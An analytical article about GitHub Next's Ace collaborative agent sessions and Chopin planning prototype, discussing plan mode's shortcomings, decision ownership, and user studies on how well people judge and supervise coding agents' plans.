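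Sessions are open to the whole team by default, which some people dislike. Appleton compared this to Figma, a shared design tool, where a designer may leave a file as soon as a colleague's cursor starts hovering over it. She could also imagine a junior developer not wanting a senior one to see their questions to the agent, and said Ace would have private sessions. These seem necessary, but juniors will probably use them for their most basic questions, and a senior colleague could have learned from those what the juniors haven't understood.

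The GitHub Next team found that working in Ace made them ask for each other's opinions much more often, and they learned from seeing how others prompted. This is the only evidence from regular use, and it comes from the people who built the tool. Appleton noted that they are a small, mostly senior team, so they have less to fear from an open session than most teams.

### What became of Ace

In the spring, Appleton expected to give people early access to Ace within a couple of months at the latest. The team planned to test it with a few thousand users and learn how they collaborated.

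In June, GitHub released a desktop product that is much closer to the picture at the start of her talk. At launch, GitHub (2026) described the Copilot app as having a "My Work" view where a developer can follow several agents at once, perhaps one investigating a bug while another responds to review comments. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026), each session has its own worktree, a separate working copy of the code. Worktrees keep parallel tasks apart, as Ace's cloud computers do, but Appleton finds them difficult to use, and they don't let her bring a colleague into her running environment. GitHub's launch material presented the app as a way for one person to supervise many agents, whereas Ace puts several people in charge of the same agent.

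When Gazit spoke at the World's Fair, he still hoped to open Ace's technical preview "later this month", but there is no sign that it opened. In its introduction to Chopin, GitHub Next announced that Ace was "currently paused until further notice" because it was complex and hard to ship. The pause therefore isn't evidence that teams would dislike open sessions and shared prompting. GitHub Next doesn't seem to have published any findings from outside users, so nobody can yet tell how larger or less experienced teams would respond to these practices.

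Ace is now available in another form, although GitHub Next's *Projects* page lists it under neither active nor archived work. The new version probably came after the pause, since the announcement of the pause doesn't mention it, but its site, GitHub Next's *ace*, is undated. It is free, open-source software that runs on users' own Macs and doesn't rely on a GitHub service. Teammates connect over a private network and pay for their own use of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. They can still join each other's chats and direct each other's agents.

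Moving Ace off the cloud made it easier to share but more dangerous to use. An agent can work with everything on a developer's computer, including Apple's programming tools and devices plugged into the computer. But it runs with the developer's privileges and can change files outside the project, so GitHub Next warns people to work only with those they would trust with the machine. Teammates can't direct someone's agent until its owner allows it. The work stops when the owner closes the laptop, unless the team has set up its own cloud computer.

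## Plans that people can question and edit: the Chopin prototype

When GitHub Next paused Ace, it moved the idea of a jointly edited plan into a smaller prototype called Chopin, which Appleton and her colleague Krzysztof Cieślak introduced in September 2026. Chopin is only for planning. A team writes a plan with an agent's help, then gives it to the coding agent of their choice.

In GitHub Next's introduction, Appleton and Cieślak explain that the coding agent follows a plan to build the code, and reviewers can then compare the result with the plan as a record of what people wanted. That record matters more as fewer developers read diffs closely, because a reviewer who doesn't know what the team intended can check that the code runs but not that it is the right code.

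### What is wrong with plan mode

Plan mode became popular with Anthropic's Claude Code in June 2025, although lesser-known tools such as Cline already had it. Some developers combine it with "grill-me", a set of instructions by Matt Pocock that makes the agent question them exhaustively about what they want before it plans.

Appleton and Cieślak approve of the questioning. Their first complaint is that developers can't interact with the resulting plan. A developer might answer 37 questions, receive a plan of 3,000 words, and then only be able to accept or reject it. In a terminal, the plan is a block of text that nobody can edit. Desktop apps format it better but still don't allow direct edits, and some show only part of it in a preview. The developer can't point at a paragraph and ask why the agent recommends that approach. They have to remember every objection while reading, type them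 all into one chat box, and hope the agent deals with each. They also can't be sure that all 37 answers made it into the plan.

A developer can press "accept" and let the work start without knowing what the plan will change, why it takes one approach over another, or which of their answers the agent dropped. Someone who understood the plan would notice if the diff departed from it. The Copilot Workspace team also hoped for this kind of understanding, but Henley's experience suggests that letting people edit a plan doesn't guarantee it. Appleton and Cieślak ask what it would take for people to "feel they have fully understood" a plan and taken part in its key decisions. That standard is a little low, because people can feel they have understood a plan when they haven't.

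The second complaint, which Appleton had already made in her Ace talk, is that developers plan alone. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) supports this indirectly. It found that few open-source projects publish their agents' plan files, and the researchers suspect that many more developers keep plans on their own machines.

Appleton and Cieślak also want to know who owns each decision. A colleague reading a finished plan can't tell whether a person or the agent chose an approach, whether anyone from design looked at it, or why the team preferred it to the alternative. The reasoning is in a private chat log, if there was any reasoning. In the plan files that projects do publish, the most common contents are implementation steps, file locations, and tests, so reasons are not among the top three. Appleton and Cieślak say that they don't want names in order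 to assign blame. They want colleagues to know which decisions to question and which ones somebody has already thought through. (A name can also stop people from asking, especially if it is their manager's.)

Their last complaint is that plans are nearly all text. They put silent reading at 238 words a minute and a frontier model's output at about 4,500 tokens a minute. At those speeds, a 3,000-word plan takes about a minute to write and nearly 13 minutes to read. They think diagrams would work better for showing architecture, relationships between parts and events over time. They cite the long evolutionary history of human vision, which suggests that people read diagrams quickly but doesn't show that an agent can draw them accurately. People might also be less likely to question a tidy diagram that leaves out an important connection than a clumsy paragraph.

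### From first draft to handover

A team can start a plan in Chopin or bring in one already started with another agent. Each plan belongs to a GitHub repository, and anyone with access to the repository can open the plan. Teammates can edit the document at the same time, and the agent's edits appear like any other user's. The document can hold charts, diagrams, tabs and mathematical formulas as well as text. People can use a chat beside the document to talk to each other or ask the agent for changes.

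Chopin's planning agent can edit the document and read pull requests but has no access to a file system, according to *What is the tech stack of this project?*, a forum thread in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answers questions about Chopin's code. The agent therefore shouldn't be able to start building before the team has agreed.

Anyone who disagrees with part of the plan can attach a comment thread to it, and the agent can then revise the plan to resolve the thread. People can also insert a research block, a question for the agent to investigate, and the agent's report appears there in the plan. GitHub Next calls this feature rough.

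Chopin keeps a log of decisions, drawn from the results of comment threads and people's answers to the agent's questions. Each entry links to the relevant part of the plan, and GitHub Next says the links stay current when the plan changes. But GitHub Next describes no way to assign a decision to a person or to establish who has the final word. That is a large omission in a tool whose makers complain about unclear ownership, and Ace had the same problem.

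A developer's usual coding agent can fetch the finished plan from Chopin and start work. It fetches the plan through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools.

Chopin was at a very early stage in September. Appleton and Cieślak open-sourced the code but advised people not to use it yet, and hoped to have it ready for early testers in about a month. They also hope it will influence the shared planning documents that a separate GitHub team is working on for github.com.

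### A dispute about saved stories

The following example is invented, because GitHub Next demonstrates these features separately and doesn't follow a disagreement from beginning to end. The team behind the calm Hacker News app from Appleton's talk wants to let readers save stories for later. The agent's draft plan stores each reader's list in a database, so readers will have to create accounts.

A designer starts a thread on that sentence, asking why a calm app needs a sign-up form. A developer replies that a list stored in the browser won't follow a reader from laptop to phone. The designer adds a research block asking how the app remembers readers' other choices. The agent finds an old pull request for colour themes, which stored each reader's choice in the browser.

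The product manager decides that saved stories should go in the browser too, and that the team will reconsider accounts if readers ask for them. The agent rewrites the sentence and removes the sign-up page from the plan, and the log links the decision to the new text. When the team hands over the plan, the coding agent receives an instruction to store saved stories in the browser and not to add accounts. If the diff includes a users table anyway, a reviewer can see that it contradicts the plan. A new colleague who wonders why the app has no accounts can read the argument.

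However, as GitHub Next describes it, Chopin didn't require the product manager to make this decision. A minute earlier, the designer could have told the agent to settle the thread. The log also has an entry only because the designer noticed the sentence. If the draft had limited readers to 50 saved stories and nobody had commented, the agent would have made that decision alone, which is the kind of decision Appleton and Cieślak want to expose. A careful reader could look for parts of the plan with no linked decision, but most uncontroversial parts wouldn't have one either.

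### Changing course after the work begins

Appleton and Cieślak say planning matters so much because people no longer take part in implementation: "We can't adjust and redirect decisions once the work begins". Five months earlier, in her Ace talk, which GitHub Next dates to 9 April 2026, Appleton called planning and building "a continuous cycle" and said teams had to reach agreement constantly, alongside implementation. She may have since changed her mind, but the two statements also describe different stretches of time.

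The September claim is too strong as a description of what developers do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of the developers surveyed said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed, mostly when it strayed from the task's intent, scope or direction. Many wanted more chances to intervene, with 65% wanting the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code and 57% wanting it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Ace also let teammates redirect an agent. The claim is more accurate when an agent finishes in a few minutes or one person is running a dozen agents, because nobody has time to follow along.

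The two positions are compatible if a plan covers one short run of an agent and the team revises it before the next run. The app's team could build the saved stories feature, discover that readers keep losing their lists, and reopen the thread about accounts. This works best if people make the decisions that would be hard to reverse in advance and leave the others until they can see a working version.

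Chopin is only partly suited to this. Its decision log can change along with the plan, but GitHub Next describes only the handover from the plan to the coding agent, not a step in which the team brings what it learned from the code back to the plan. Ace had the plan, the agent and a running preview in one place, so moving the plan into a separate tool may make the cycle harder to maintain.

### Whether people notice a bad plan

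People are often poor at judging an agent's plan, at least with unfamiliar tools. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people supervising an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or repaying a credit card. For each task, the agent wrote a plan and carried it out in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the plan and, separately, half could correct the agent's actions one at a time, which made four groups. Three of the original plans were correct and three had faults.

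The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. They counted an answer as correct if someone trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted any other. Without any editing, a person who trusted every plan would have been right half the time. All four groups scored 50% or 51%, so being able to edit didn't make people better at judging plans.

The clearest failure involved a request to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one. Between 80% and 89% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, though it failed every time. Editing raised the success rate to only between 10% and 13%.

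Editing also made good plans worse. On the three tasks where the plan was already correct, average plan quality fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, the rate of correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who took part in planning also reported more mental demand and frustration.

These results may not apply directly to software teams. The participants were online workers using GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and the error in the currency plan depended on a rule they had just learned from a tutorial. The scoring was also harsh in places. The credit-card plan had a fault, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time with no human involvement, so people had some reason to trust it. A team planning its own product knows far more about what it wants, but its plans are likely to be longer and more technical.

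Experience may not solve the problem. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents heavily, 12 of them at Microsoft, GitHub's parent company. The developers supervised agents by configuring them beforehand, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. But they found agents' code difficult to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Code can pass tests based on a faulty plan and still be wrong, so later review may not catch a mistake that developers missed in the plan.

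Chopin makes decisions and their origins visible. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a similar approach in three user studies of how people check the steps an agent has taken. People using an ordinary list of steps and summaries missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly improved. This is discouraging for Chopin, because a decision log could also make a team more confident without improving its judgments.

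Comparing the finished work with the plan may not catch the remaining errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no obvious failure. Those who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. A plan that named a specific result to check might have helped them, so Appleton and Cieślak have good reason to insist on clear validation requirements.

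All of this evidence concerns individuals, whereas Chopin shows several people the same plan. A designer may catch what a developer overlooks, as in the dispute about accounts. But each of them may also skim the plan, assuming that somebody else has read it properly.

### The return of the big specification

Detailed plans have a bad history in software. In *Pairing with AI #3* (2026), a programmer whose career goes back to the 1990s recalls about ten years of "big design up front", with long meetings about hypothetical scenarios, planning documents that covered months of work, and missed deadlines. The finished products typically didn't match what people needed, because nobody could react to them until the end.

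Chopin could encourage the same habits. An editor with charts, tabs and research reports makes it easy to keep adding to a plan, and an agent can readily supply the text. Reading five 3,000-word plans a day would take each team member more than an hour.

The best reply is that the old plans failed largely because feedback took months. An agent can build a feature in minutes or hours, so a team can write a short plan, look at the result and revise the plan the same day. The programmer in *Pairing with AI #3* argues for this kind of iterative planning but still has agents write a plan before implementing anything. This reply holds only if people can change their decisions after the work has started. It relies on what Appleton said in April and is hard to reconcile with what she and Cieślak wrote in September.

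They do suggest that people could get feedback before the handover by prototyping several design directions in a plan's thread, instead of only arguing about them. They hadn't built this by September. With it, the designer and the developer could have tried the app with and without accounts before anyone had to choose.
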